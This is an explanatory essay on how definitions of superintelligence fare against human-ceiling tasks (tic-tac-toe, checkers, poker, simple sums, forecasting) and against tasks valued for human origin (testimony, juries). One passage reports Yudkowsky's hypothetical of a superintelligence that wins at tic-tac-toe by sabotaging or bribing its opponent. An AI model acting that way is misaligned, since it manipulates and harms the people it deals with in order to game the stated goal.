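# Human-ceiling tasks and tasks valued for being done by humans

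## Why two kinds of task trouble definitions of superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence far more capable than any person. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known call to ban it, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025. The institute had circulated a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month halt to AI training. The 2025 statement's signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reports that Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide, also signed. More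 than 71,000 people have now signed.

The call does not define what it would ban. The closest it comes is an introductory paragraph in which the institute writes that leading AI companies aim to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement of the campaign, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks", which a system could satisfy while performing worse than people on a third of them.

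The idea is much older than the petition. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage. Good used this definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, since designing machines is one of those intellectual activities. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind.

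In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the definition that most people now quote, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offered it tentatively, as the extract in *AI as IA* (2025) shows, and left open how such an intellect would work and whether it would have any subjective experience. Bostrom's earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence* (2009), was stricter and required a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain".

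These definitions count an AI as superintelligent only if it beats humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Good's is the strictest because it has no qualifier such as "essentially" or "virtually". But at some tasks people already do as well as anyone could, and at others people want the work because a person did it. It is hard to see how an AI could beat humans at either kind.

### Three requirements in one phrase

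Short definitions of this sort leave choices unstated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI at roughly human level. Calling a system "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. The phrase in the Statement is more explicit about the humans, but it still combines three requirements: strictly better performance, a comparison with all humans, and coverage of nearly every task.

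The Statement requires a system to "significantly" outperform people, which means doing better than they do by a clear margin, so a tie fails. Definitions of AGI are usually less demanding. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports the common definition as a system that would "match or exceed" human capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. An AI that only ever drew with human experts at some game would meet that definition for the game, but not the Statement's.

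If a superintelligence must outperform "all humans", it has to beat the best person at each task, who will be one person for chess and another for translating Hungarian verse. The phrase leaves unclear whether the humans may work together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people, which is a much higher standard than beating any one expert.

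The meaning of "essentially all cognitive tasks" depends on how tasks are counted, and the institute did not specify a method. Arithmetic might be one task, or each sum might be a separate task. If each sum is separate, there are infinitely many tasks, and schoolchildren can do many of them perfectly.

Suppose a task can be scored, and let *h* be the best human score, *m* the AI's score and *b* the best possible score. The task's headroom is *b* − *h*. Since *m* cannot exceed *b*, the AI's winning margin, *m* − *h*, cannot exceed the headroom. If *d* is the smallest margin that counts as significant, an AI can meet the first two requirements, and therefore the definition, only on tasks with headroom of at least *d*.

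A human-ceiling task has no headroom at all, because people already reach the best possible result. Tic-tac-toe is the standard example. It is a solved game, meaning that there is a proof of how it ends if neither side makes a mistake, and it ends in a draw. An adult who has learned a short set of rules makes no mistakes. Against that adult the most brilliant machine imaginable will draw, and go on drawing for as long as anyone cares to watch. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence escapes the problem by letting optimal performance count as well as a win.)

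Near-ceiling tasks are those at which skilled people may come so close to the best possible result that little improvement is left. For example, if a proofreader finds 99 of the 100 misprints in a book, an AI that finds all 100 does better by only one misprint, which is not *significantly* better if *d* is large enough. So the words that make the definition sound demanding also enlarge the set of tasks on which no AI could satisfy it. "Significantly" raises *d*. "All humans" raises *h*, because a single person at the ceiling is enough to leave no room for improvement, and allowing teams raises it again.

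The argument from human-ceiling tasks holds only if the score measures the result alone. People can already add seven and five correctly, so a machine cannot beat them on accuracy, but if speed also counts, a pocket calculator beats everyone alive.

Human-origin tasks cause a different problem, because people value the result wholly or partly because a human produced it. An eyewitness telling a court about a road collision is one example. Witnesses misremember, so there is plenty of room for a more accurate account, and a machine might well produce one from skid marks and phone records. But the court asked to hear from somebody who stood on the pavement and saw the cars hit, so the task seems to rule out any machine, however intelligent.

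### What "only a human can do it" may mean

Whether human-origin tasks rule out machines depends on what people mean by "only a human can do this." They use the phrase for at least three situations, which have different consequences for a definition of superintelligence.

They may mean that they would value the result less if they knew where it came from. A reader who loves a poem may love it less after learning that an AI wrote it, even though the words are the same. The origin premium is the extra value people give a thing when they believe a human made or did it. A blind comparison, in which judges do not know whether a human or an AI produced each piece, separates this premium from the quality of the work. Suppose that judges prefer the AI's poem when they read blind and the human's poem once they see the names. The AI has then outperformed the poet on quality, but not on what readers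 would choose to have. The Statement's wording does not settle which of these counts as outperforming. Even when an origin premium exists, it is limited in size, and good enough work by an AI might outweigh it.

The eyewitness case is different because the task description itself requires a human, namely *a person who saw the collision*, to tell the court what happened. A machine-written statement could deceive every judge in a blind comparison and still not be testimony by such a person. More intelligence would not change this, which is strange for a cognitive task, and one may reasonably doubt that the machine's failure reveals any lack of intelligence. The same description also excludes nearly every human, however intelligent, because they did not see the collision. If the task were instead to give the most accurate available account of the collision, a machine could compete. Anyone who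 wants to use such a task against an "essentially all" definition therefore has to explain why the narrower description is the right one.

The phrase may also mean only that a rule reserves the task for humans. If the law admits only people to a jury, an AI cannot serve on one, however well it could weigh the evidence. But a legislature could repeal that law without changing the AI's abilities. The institute wrote of systems that *can* outperform humans, which most naturally refers to ability rather than permission, and on that reading a legal bar is irrelevant.

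Some of these rules may rest on beliefs about legitimacy, which are harder to change than statutes. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to take on writing, interpreting and administering law, and argues that this will call legal theory into question to the extent that it grounds the legitimacy of legal institutions in their human origins. For someone who holds a theory of that kind, a faultless verdict from a machine lacks the legitimacy of a mediocre human one, even if the law permits machine verdicts. The jury's task is then both reserved for humans by law and valued for its human origin, and a verdict may even be defined as a decision made by humans.

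### What depends on the wording

These problems matter in practice because people want to attach consequences to the word "superintelligence". Aguilera Briones observes of AGI that whoever sets the operative definition also sets the moment when people can say it has arrived, and that this moment can trigger or defer regulation. If no system could satisfy the definition in a prohibition, the prohibition would never apply. Suppose a statute copied Good's unhedged definition, and prosecutors took a company to court for building a system that outdoes everyone alive at science, strategy, persuasion and programming. The defence could present a drawn game of tic-tac-toe as a task at which the system did not outdo a human. If the definition were limited to "essentially all" tasks, the defence would be harder, but the lawyers could still point to simple sums and easy games, then to the work of witnesses,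 jurors and portrait painters, and split each into as many separate tasks as the court allowed.

Critics of a ban have mostly worried about the opposite failure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Shapira hosted the debate and transcribed it in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball argued that a ban needs a law, that the law would have to define superintelligence, and that the definition would cover systems people want. His example was an AI that has largely solved mathematics and reasons about law better than any human, which he expects by about 2030 and does not consider inherently dangerous. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Companies would instead have to satisfy independent experts that a product will not cause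 certain harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, much as drug makers must before selling a medicine.

If Tegmark is right, the wording of the Statement matters less. Zvi Mowshowitz, a signatory who blogs as thezvi, takes a similar view in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He argues that people sign to make opposition common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone else objects too, and that detailed policy can come later. The post also reports Tegmark's comparison to child labour, which people rightly demanded an end to before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

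The comparison seems a fair defence of a petition, but it does not protect a law that borrows the petition's words, because someone eventually had to write down an age. The bills that lawmakers introduced in London and Washington in September 2026 use different words. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines superintelligence as AI with cognitive performance so far above ours that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition does not depend on a comparison across tasks, so an AI could meet it even if it could only draw with humans at tic-tac-toe.

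A simpler reply is that "essentially" was included to allow for exactly these exceptions. Someone who says that essentially all the shops are shut is not wrong if a station kiosk is open. Nobody who signed the Statement was thinking about tic-tac-toe, and a court that excused a company because its system could not outperform people at that game would be reading the words perversely. The history of the definitions gives this reply some support. Wilks (2019), discussing Bostrom, explains that the definition must refer to many domains because computers have long outperformed us in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. On that account, the breadth requirement is meant to keep a chess program from counting as superintelligent, and a few leftover tasks hardly matter. Good's argument requires even less. A machine must surpass people at designing machines for the intelligence explosion to begin,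 but its performance at tic-tac-toe or as a witness makes no difference.

The reply works better for some tasks than for others, however, because the definitions contain two kinds of hedge. "Essentially" and "virtually" limit the number of exceptions, while Bostrom's "significant" and "of interest" limit the definition to tasks that matter. Tic-tac-toe does not matter, so Bostrom's wording excludes it. Testimony and jury service do, so an AI that falls short on them can qualify only if they are among the limited number of exceptions. The Statement has only the hedge about numbers, which permits any exception, however important the task, as long as there are not too many. The institute did not indicate how many would be too many, or whether to count them by the task, by the hours people spend on them or by what people would pay.

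## Tic-tac-toe and simple sums: tasks people can do perfectly

"Essentially all" allows only a few exceptions, so it matters how many human-ceiling tasks exist. Games are a good place to start counting because their rules are exact enough for someone to prove what the best possible result is. For most other tasks, nobody knows the best possible score, so it is hard to say how close people come to it.

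### How to solve a game

Researchers distinguish three levels of solution for a game, following the computer scientist Victor Allis's 1994 thesis. An ultra-weak solution proves how the game ends if both sides play perfectly, but need not show how to play that way. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures this result from the starting position. A strong solution covers every legal position, including those reached only through mistakes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) explain in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* that Allis also required weak and strong solutions to run on reasonable resources. Without that condition, chess would count as solved, since a computer with unlimited time could try every line of play.

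Hex is a game whose ultra-weak solution gives little help in playing it. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, each trying to join a different pair of opposite sides. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026) recounts John Nash's argument that the first player can always win. A full board always contains exactly one winning connection, so there are no draws. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could put a stone anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy, and the extra stone could only help. Both players would then have a sure win, which is impossible. The argument doesn't identify the winning moves, and on large boards nobody knows them.

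Connect Four is at the other extreme. Players drop discs into an upright frame of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. Two people solved the game independently in 1988. Böck (2025) went further in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, producing a table that gives the outcome of every position. The table took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core and fills 89.6 gigabytes. The first player can force a win by opening in the centre, although a perfect opponent can delay it until the 41st of the 42 discs.

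Böck's program worked backwards from full boards, and a person can use the same reasoning to solve tic-tac-toe by hand. In the position below, it is X's turn, and the numbers mark the empty squares.

```
 X | O | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 O | X | X
```

The game can continue in only six ways.

| X plays | O replies | How the game ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | X fills square 4: draw |
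| 3 | 4 | X takes square 6 and wins down the right-hand column |
| 4 | 3 | O has won on the diagonal |
| 4 | 6 | X fills square 3: draw |
| 6 | 3 | O has won on the diagonal |
| 6 | 4 | X takes square 3 and wins down the right-hand column |

O moves after X, so the analysis starts with O's choices. If X plays 4, O can win or draw, and chooses to win. If X plays 6, O can win or lose, and again chooses to win. If X plays 3, the best O can do is draw. X therefore plays 3, since the other two moves lose. The position is worth a draw, and anyone analysing the positions one move earlier can use that value.

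Repeating this step leads back to the empty board. The work is manageable because nine squares that each hold an X, an O or nothing allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, most of which never arise in play. The empty board is also worth a draw. A move can preserve or worsen the value of the mover's position but cannot improve it, so a player who never makes a move that worsens it never loses. A careful person could draw even against AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power, provided that AIXI could act only by making moves in the game.

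People can play perfectly without the table by following a few rules. They complete a line when they can, block the opponent's line when they must, and otherwise avoid letting the opponent make two threats at once.

### Solved games that people still lose

A game is a human-ceiling task only if people can play it perfectly, so proving that it is a draw is not enough. People cannot play checkers perfectly, although one person came remarkably close.

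In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved, in a project begun in 1989, that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to list. They instead worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the opening moves until the lines needed for the proof reached this database. The result is a weak solution, which lets a program get at least a draw against anyone, playing either colour.

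The best human player was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor and Baptist minister who died in 1995. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of Tinsley's life. The 2007 paper gives only three for 1950 to 1991, probably because it leaves out exhibition and casual games. Two of the seven came in 1992 against Chinook, the program that Schaeffer's team built, in a match that Tinsley still won 4–2 with 33 draws. Tinsley had won an earlier match against Chinook 1–0 with 13 draws. In one game of that earlier match, Tinsley told Schaeffer after Chinook's tenth move that he would regret it. Chinook would have had to search sixty moves ahead to find the reason. A third match, in 1994, stopped after six draws because Tinsley was ill.

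Over those 59 games Tinsley lost two and drew 52. Chinook was not yet perfect, and a perfect opponent might have won a few more. But if outperforming someone "significantly" requires winning, say, one game in ten, even a perfect player might not have significantly outperformed Tinsley. Judged by game results, checkers was a near-ceiling task while Tinsley was alive. Schaeffer and colleagues write that by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than all human players, but this was partly because Tinsley, the strongest of them, had died. The Statement does not specify whether "all humans" includes people who have died.

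Poker leaves people more room to improve. Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of the game with fixed bet sizes. The players cannot see each other's cards and luck affects every hand, so perfect play means a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy, Cepheus, that comes very close. Their program played against itself for 1,579 rounds, recording how much better each alternative action would have done and shifting towards the better ones. This took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers. The best possible opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the game's unit of stakes) per hand against Cepheus.

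The researchers call the game "essentially" solved, meaning that even a perfect opponent could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player in a lifetime of play. They define a lifetime as 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over 61 million has a standard error of 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.00064. Multiplying by 1.64, for 95% confidence, gives a margin of roughly a thousandth of a big blind per hand.

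A much shorter experiment is enough to distinguish people from Cepheus. After the team put it online, 821 usernames played at least 500 hands each. The researchers ranked these players on half of their hands and measured them on the other half, so that they would not mistake luck for skill. The top fifth lost 0.087 big blinds per hand. For comparison, a professional hopes to win 0.05 per hand from a weaker opponent. World-class professionals would presumably lose less than the top fifth did. Polaris, an earlier program that narrowly beat professionals in 2008, loses about 0.022 per hand to Cepheus, which suggests a modest gap even at the top. The gap takes many hands to show. Assuming the same standard deviation, a player from that top fifth would still finish ahead of Cepheus in about three out of ten 1,000-hand sessions.

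Researchers continue to solve games, and most of the recent solutions are also out of human reach. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a computational proof that Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, is a draw. Some people dispute the result, but *2023 ACG Solution Methods* (2023), a set of slides on solving games, lists it beside checkers and limit poker. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covered all 15,765,750 deals of a small game whose board changes with the deal, and *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) solved the number puzzle 2048 on a smaller board.

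A patient person might learn one of the solutions from 2026. In the transversal game, players take turns placing stones on an *n* × *n* grid, and the first to have *n* stones with no two in the same row or column wins. *The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (2026) gives a new proof that the first player can always win on boards of 4 × 4 and larger, using at most *n* + 2 stones. On a 3 × 3 board the game is a draw, which a mathematician can prove by hand. By contrast, the winning strategy in *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026), where players race to complete a square, is a table that a computer produced by solving 179 million positions on the 5 × 5 board. Another program confirmed the table by checking every possible reply.

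Go is much further from a full solution. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved boards of up to 30 points, including eleven boards that nobody had solved under any rules. The standard board has 361 points. Their program solves the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes, while the previous best took over five hours. They also found that the best possible result can depend on an obscure rule called superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. On a 4 × 7 board, the first player can win by all 28 points under a simpler repetition rule, but by only 12 under superko.

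Bowling and colleagues call a game "trivial" if people can solve it without a machine, and the games that people play perfectly are mostly trivial in this sense. Nim, one such game, takes slightly more skill than tic-tac-toe. Players take turns to remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning method is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, with a single one in the middle column, so the first player takes two counters from the heap of 3. Any move the opponent then makes leaves an odd number of ones in some column, and the first player can make every column even again. A person who moves first from these heaps and follows this method therefore beats any machine. If the two alternate who goes first and the machine also plays perfectly, they win equally often.

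Only a few well-known games are human-ceiling tasks, far fewer than the number of games that have been solved. But it is easy to list many more, because Nim has infinitely many starting positions and anyone can quickly invent another game as simple as tic-tac-toe. As with sums, whether these count as one exception or millions depends on how one counts tasks.

### Letting optimal play count

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, avoids the counting problem by changing what the machine must achieve. He sorts machine performance in a domain, or class of problems, into five levels.

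| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| Optimal | No higher score is possible |
| Strongly superhuman | Clearly ahead of even the best person |
| Weakly superhuman | Usually ahead of everyone, and always ahead of most people |
| Par-human | Roughly level with most people, with some strengths and some weaknesses |
| Subhuman | Behind most people |

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. In the earlier notation, the Statement's wording requires *m* − *h* ≥ *d* on a task, while Yudkowsky's requires either that or *m* = *b*. His own example, tic-tac-toe, fits his definition because a perfect machine meets the second condition by tying.

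Chinook's career illustrates these levels and a gap between them. The program was strongly superhuman in 1996, and the 2007 proof made optimal play possible. In 1992, it was good enough to challenge for the world title but lost to Tinsley. It was then better than par-human but not better than all humans most of the time, and the scheme has no level for a program that can beat everyone except one person.

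Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage the other player, for example by setting off the fire alarm while they were thinking or offering them money to put an O in the wrong corner. The game would be recorded as a win, but most people would say the machine had shown its superiority at something other than tic-tac-toe. A draw would remain a fair measure of the task as the rules define it, though anyone worried about what such a machine might do would care more about the sabotage.

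In game theory, an "optimal" strategy keeps a player safe against the best opponent, but it doesn't necessarily score as highly as possible against a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. This ties on average against every opponent, even a six-year-old, while an adult who notices that the child likes to open with rock can do better. The solution to checkers has a milder form of the same defect. The team needed only to prove a draw, so the stored proof may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. An "optimal" machine could therefore do worse than a person against ordinary opponents. To prevent this, the definition would have to specify optimal play as the best achievable score against the opponents the machine actually meets.

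On near-ceiling tasks, a machine that cannot win by a significant margin must make no mistakes. The poker program Cepheus would fail this requirement if it were read literally, since a perfect opponent could in principle win a tiny fraction of a blind from it. Bowling and colleagues' standard for "essentially" solved suggests a sensible fix, which is to count a machine as near enough to optimal if a lifetime of trials would not reveal the difference.

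### Sums, letters and copied figures

Outside games, the obvious candidates are short tasks with one right answer, such as adding 47 and 38, counting the letters in "Mississippi", or copying the figure 7,316 from an invoice. Any literate adult can do these, and a correct answer can't be improved on. Such tasks far outnumber simple games, and unlike tic-tac-toe, they are part of many people's jobs.

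But people who can do a task perfectly do not do it perfectly every time. In ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles, people work out a simple rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. They answer about 91% correctly, and 97% in their best category. Experts with plenty of practice also slip, though rarely. Even if Tinsley's "thousands" of checkers games were only 2,000, his seven losses would be a rate of about one in 290. Having time to check does not remove every error either. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of their checkers proof with human analysis and found unimportant mistakes in the human analysis and none in the computer's.

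Suppose a clerk copying figures into a ledger makes one error in 200 entries and a machine makes one in 20,000, with each error independent of the others. They tie on 99.5% of entries, almost always because both are right. The machine does better on about one entry in 200, and the clerk on about one in 20,000. Someone who watched them copy a dozen figures would probably see no errors and conclude that the task had no headroom.

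Over 10,000 entries, the clerk makes 50 errors on average and the machine makes half an error. The machine has a 61% chance (0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of finishing without a mistake, while the clerk's chance is about 2 in 10²² (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The clerk has an even chance of making an error by about the 138th entry, and the machine by about the 13,900th. Each one's error rate stays constant, but the difference between them shows only over many entries, just as Cepheus's advantage at poker outweighs luck only over many hands.

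Whether the machine *significantly* outperforms the clerk depends on whether we compare their accuracy or their errors. The clerk is 99.5% accurate and the machine 99.995%, a gap of less than half a percentage point, which few people would call significant. The machine is not optimal either, since it sometimes errs. Judged by accuracy, it therefore meets neither of Yudkowsky's conditions, even though it makes a hundredth as many mistakes as the clerk. When nearly every attempt succeeds, counting errors is a much better guide than counting successes, and the difference would matter to an accountant who had to track down the 50 mistakes.

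The result changes again if the humans may work together. If two clerks enter every figure separately and check any entry on which they disagree, a mistake survives only when both write down the same wrong figure. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same entry only once in 40,000 entries, and even then their figures will usually differ. The pair can therefore expect at most 0.25 errors in 10,000 entries, which makes them more accurate than the machine. Two machines could do the same check, but if they are copies of one program, they may well misread the same smudged 7 in the same way.

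This accuracy takes the clerks time. At ten seconds an entry, one clerk needs nearly 28 hours for the ledger and a pair needs almost 56 hours of paid work between them, whereas a computer might need a few minutes. A computer can't beat a person's accuracy on a single entry, but it can over a whole ledger. Careful people working in pairs can match its accuracy even then, but the computer is still faster and cheaper.

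A task's description should include whatever the people who want the task done already care about. For bookkeeping, that means speed, cost and the number of errors in a year's accounts. Copying one figure and copying 10,000 figures by Friday are different descriptions, and a person who loses badly at the second can still tie at the first. If every description counts as a separate task, that tie is an exception to the definition, as are similar ties for every other figure anyone might copy. But a business that wants a ledger has no use for a contest over one line of it. In tic-tac-toe, a person who played 10,000 games in a row would eventually miss a threat through boredom and lose a few games to the machine, but people who play tic-tac-toe don't care about that, or about speed or cost.

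If speed counted on every task, the definition would be too easy to satisfy. A system that did what a competent person does, only faster, would outperform all humans at nearly everything, including tasks where nobody wants a faster result.

By this standard, few of the short, exact tasks in paid work are human-ceiling tasks, because people almost always want them done in bulk. The tasks that do qualify are ones like reading the time off a kitchen clock, where people need only one correct answer and a second's delay doesn't matter.

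### Tests that stop at 100%

A test can have a top score even when the ability it measures has no upper limit. If a mathematician and a bright ten-year-old both get full marks on twenty easy sums, their scores don't show the difference in their ability. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, and harder questions can remove it. Tic-tac-toe has no such remedy, because a harder version would be a different game. When people and machines both get full marks, it may therefore mean that the task can't be done any better, or only that the questions were too easy.

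Mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling further. If three answers in the key to a hundred-question test are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 97. If the best human expert scores 96, there appear to be four points left to gain, but a machine that answers correctly can gain only one. To score above 97, it would have to match wrong answers in the key, which would be a sign of cheating, such as having seen the key, or of copying other people's errors.

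An answer can also be correct under one set of rules and wrong under another. The value of the 4 × 7 Go board is 28 under the older rules but 12 under superko, and Kharma and Schintke identify the move at which the published line of best play fails once superko applies. A test that gave 28 as the answer without specifying the rules would wrongly penalise a machine that assumed superko and answered 12.

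The ConceptARC scores show how a cap at 100% interacts with the Statement's wording. In 2023 the AI systems that researchers compared with people were well behind, at 77% in their best category and about 60% in most. AI has improved enormously since then, but no score can exceed 100%. A perfect machine would beat people's overall score of 91% by nine points and their score in their best category by three. If five points is the smallest significant margin, no AI could significantly outperform people in that category. These figures describe people in general, and if even one participant solved every puzzle, a perfect machine could only tie with that participant.

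## Forecasting world events: a task with a limit set by chance

Chance limits how well some tasks can be done. Even a perfect forecaster would be surprised by some elections, so people who forecast well may already be close to the best anyone could do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

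Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many other areas, they think that irreducible error is high and that people are already near the limit it sets. This error remains however good the forecaster is, because the outcome depends partly on chance. For example, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans," especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

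If they are right, forecasting is a near-ceiling task, and a much bigger problem than tic-tac-toe for a definition that says "essentially all". Governments and companies pay for forecasts, so a definition limited to domains "of interest" would still include forecasting. If many areas are like this, there may be too many exceptions for "essentially all" to be accurate.

The prediction is less precise than it looks, because its authors admit they are unsure how much to allow for well-known but minor human limitations, such as poor calibration in forecasting. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, of the events they call 70% likely, about 70% happen.) An AI that reasoned no better than a good human team but was better calibrated would score slightly higher, and it isn't clear whether that would count against the prediction. The restriction to simple tools also matters, because a team that could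 consult the AI itself could copy its forecasts and always tie.

### The part of the score that skill cannot remove

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

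Suppose the event has a true chance *p* and the forecast is *f*. The score is (1 − *f*)² with probability *p*, and *f*² with probability 1 − *p*. The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p* − 2*pf* + *f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The second term, (*f* − *p*)², is the forecaster's error, and it is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. The first term does not contain *f*, so no forecaster can reduce it. It is largest for a coin toss, at 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as the event becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible.

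If *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21, and one who says 60% expects 0.22. The second forecaster can improve by only 0.01, because the other 0.21 is due to chance. Because the score squares the error, improvements also get smaller as the forecast approaches *p*. Halving the error from ten percentage points to five gains three-quarters of that 0.01, and removing the remaining five points gains the last quarter.

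Yet a ten-point error can be expensive, even though it adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens and the true chance is 70%, a trader who thinks the chance is 60% and sells at 60 cents loses ten cents per contract on average. Selling enough of these contracts can bankrupt the trader.

The gap between the two forecasters is also hard to detect. On any one such question, the worse forecaster has a 30% chance of scoring better, because the event has a 30% chance of not happening. The difference between their scores averages 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected gap would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only after about 320 independent questions, and a test of that size would still have only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

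All of this assumes that we know *p*, which we never do for world events. An election happens only once, and whether a candidate wins or loses doesn't tell us what the probability was. We can check calibration by grouping many forecasts together, but a well-calibrated forecaster may still fall short of the limit. Imagine 100 questions, half with a true chance of 90% and half with a true chance of 10%. A forecaster who can't tell them apart and says 50% for all of them is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, the same as if every event were a coin toss, while one who can tell them apart expects to score 0.09.

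What counts as chance also depends on what the forecaster knows. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put the probability that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but the real odds were either 0% or 100%, and better measurements settled which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where they think the uncertainty is mostly about how the future will unfold. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a god with complete foreknowledge would put the risk of nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. For practical purposes, *p* has to mean the best probability anyone could reach from the information available at the time. A forecaster who has read only the newspapers may put down to chance what better information would have let them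 predict.

Scores can therefore show that the limit is lower than people thought, but not that anyone has reached it. If a team averages 0.12 over a great many questions, the irreducible error on those questions is at most about 0.12 and could be much less. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's definition, which accepts either a win or optimal performance. There is a proof of what optimal play achieves in tic-tac-toe but none for forecasting elections, so an AI could forecast them optimally without anyone being able to confirm it.

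### Limits that earlier forecasters passed

The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting has a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level. It also doubts that there is a single human level, since the best forecaster in a village of 100 people will probably lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Evolution did not select our ancestors for forecasting accuracy, so it would be a coincidence if humans had reached the limit.

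The group also points to the field's history. Philip Tetlock began the first serious study of forecasting accuracy around 1985 and later identified "superforecasters", a small number of people who did much better than the previous best. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways of combining many people's forecasts. The group suggests that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have placed it at the level of professional pundits, in 2010 at that of individual superforecasters, and in 2020 at that of teams of superforecasters without special tools.

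This is a good reason not to assume that the best current team is at the limit. But it is little evidence of how far away the limit is, since records also keep falling as teams approach a limit, and the last record looks like the earlier ones. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that there may not be much room left for improvement. The two sides could both be right if AI can beat the best human teams, but only by a few thousandths of a Brier point. The answer would then depend on what "meaningfully" means, much as it depends on what "significantly" means in the Statement.

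### Bots against the best forecasters

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. They extended the trend in a straight line and expected AI to catch up around November 2026.

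Parity seems to have come slightly sooner. In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The benchmark combines "dataset" questions, which a program writes from regularly updated figures such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, with "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms where people were already forecasting or betting on the answer. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

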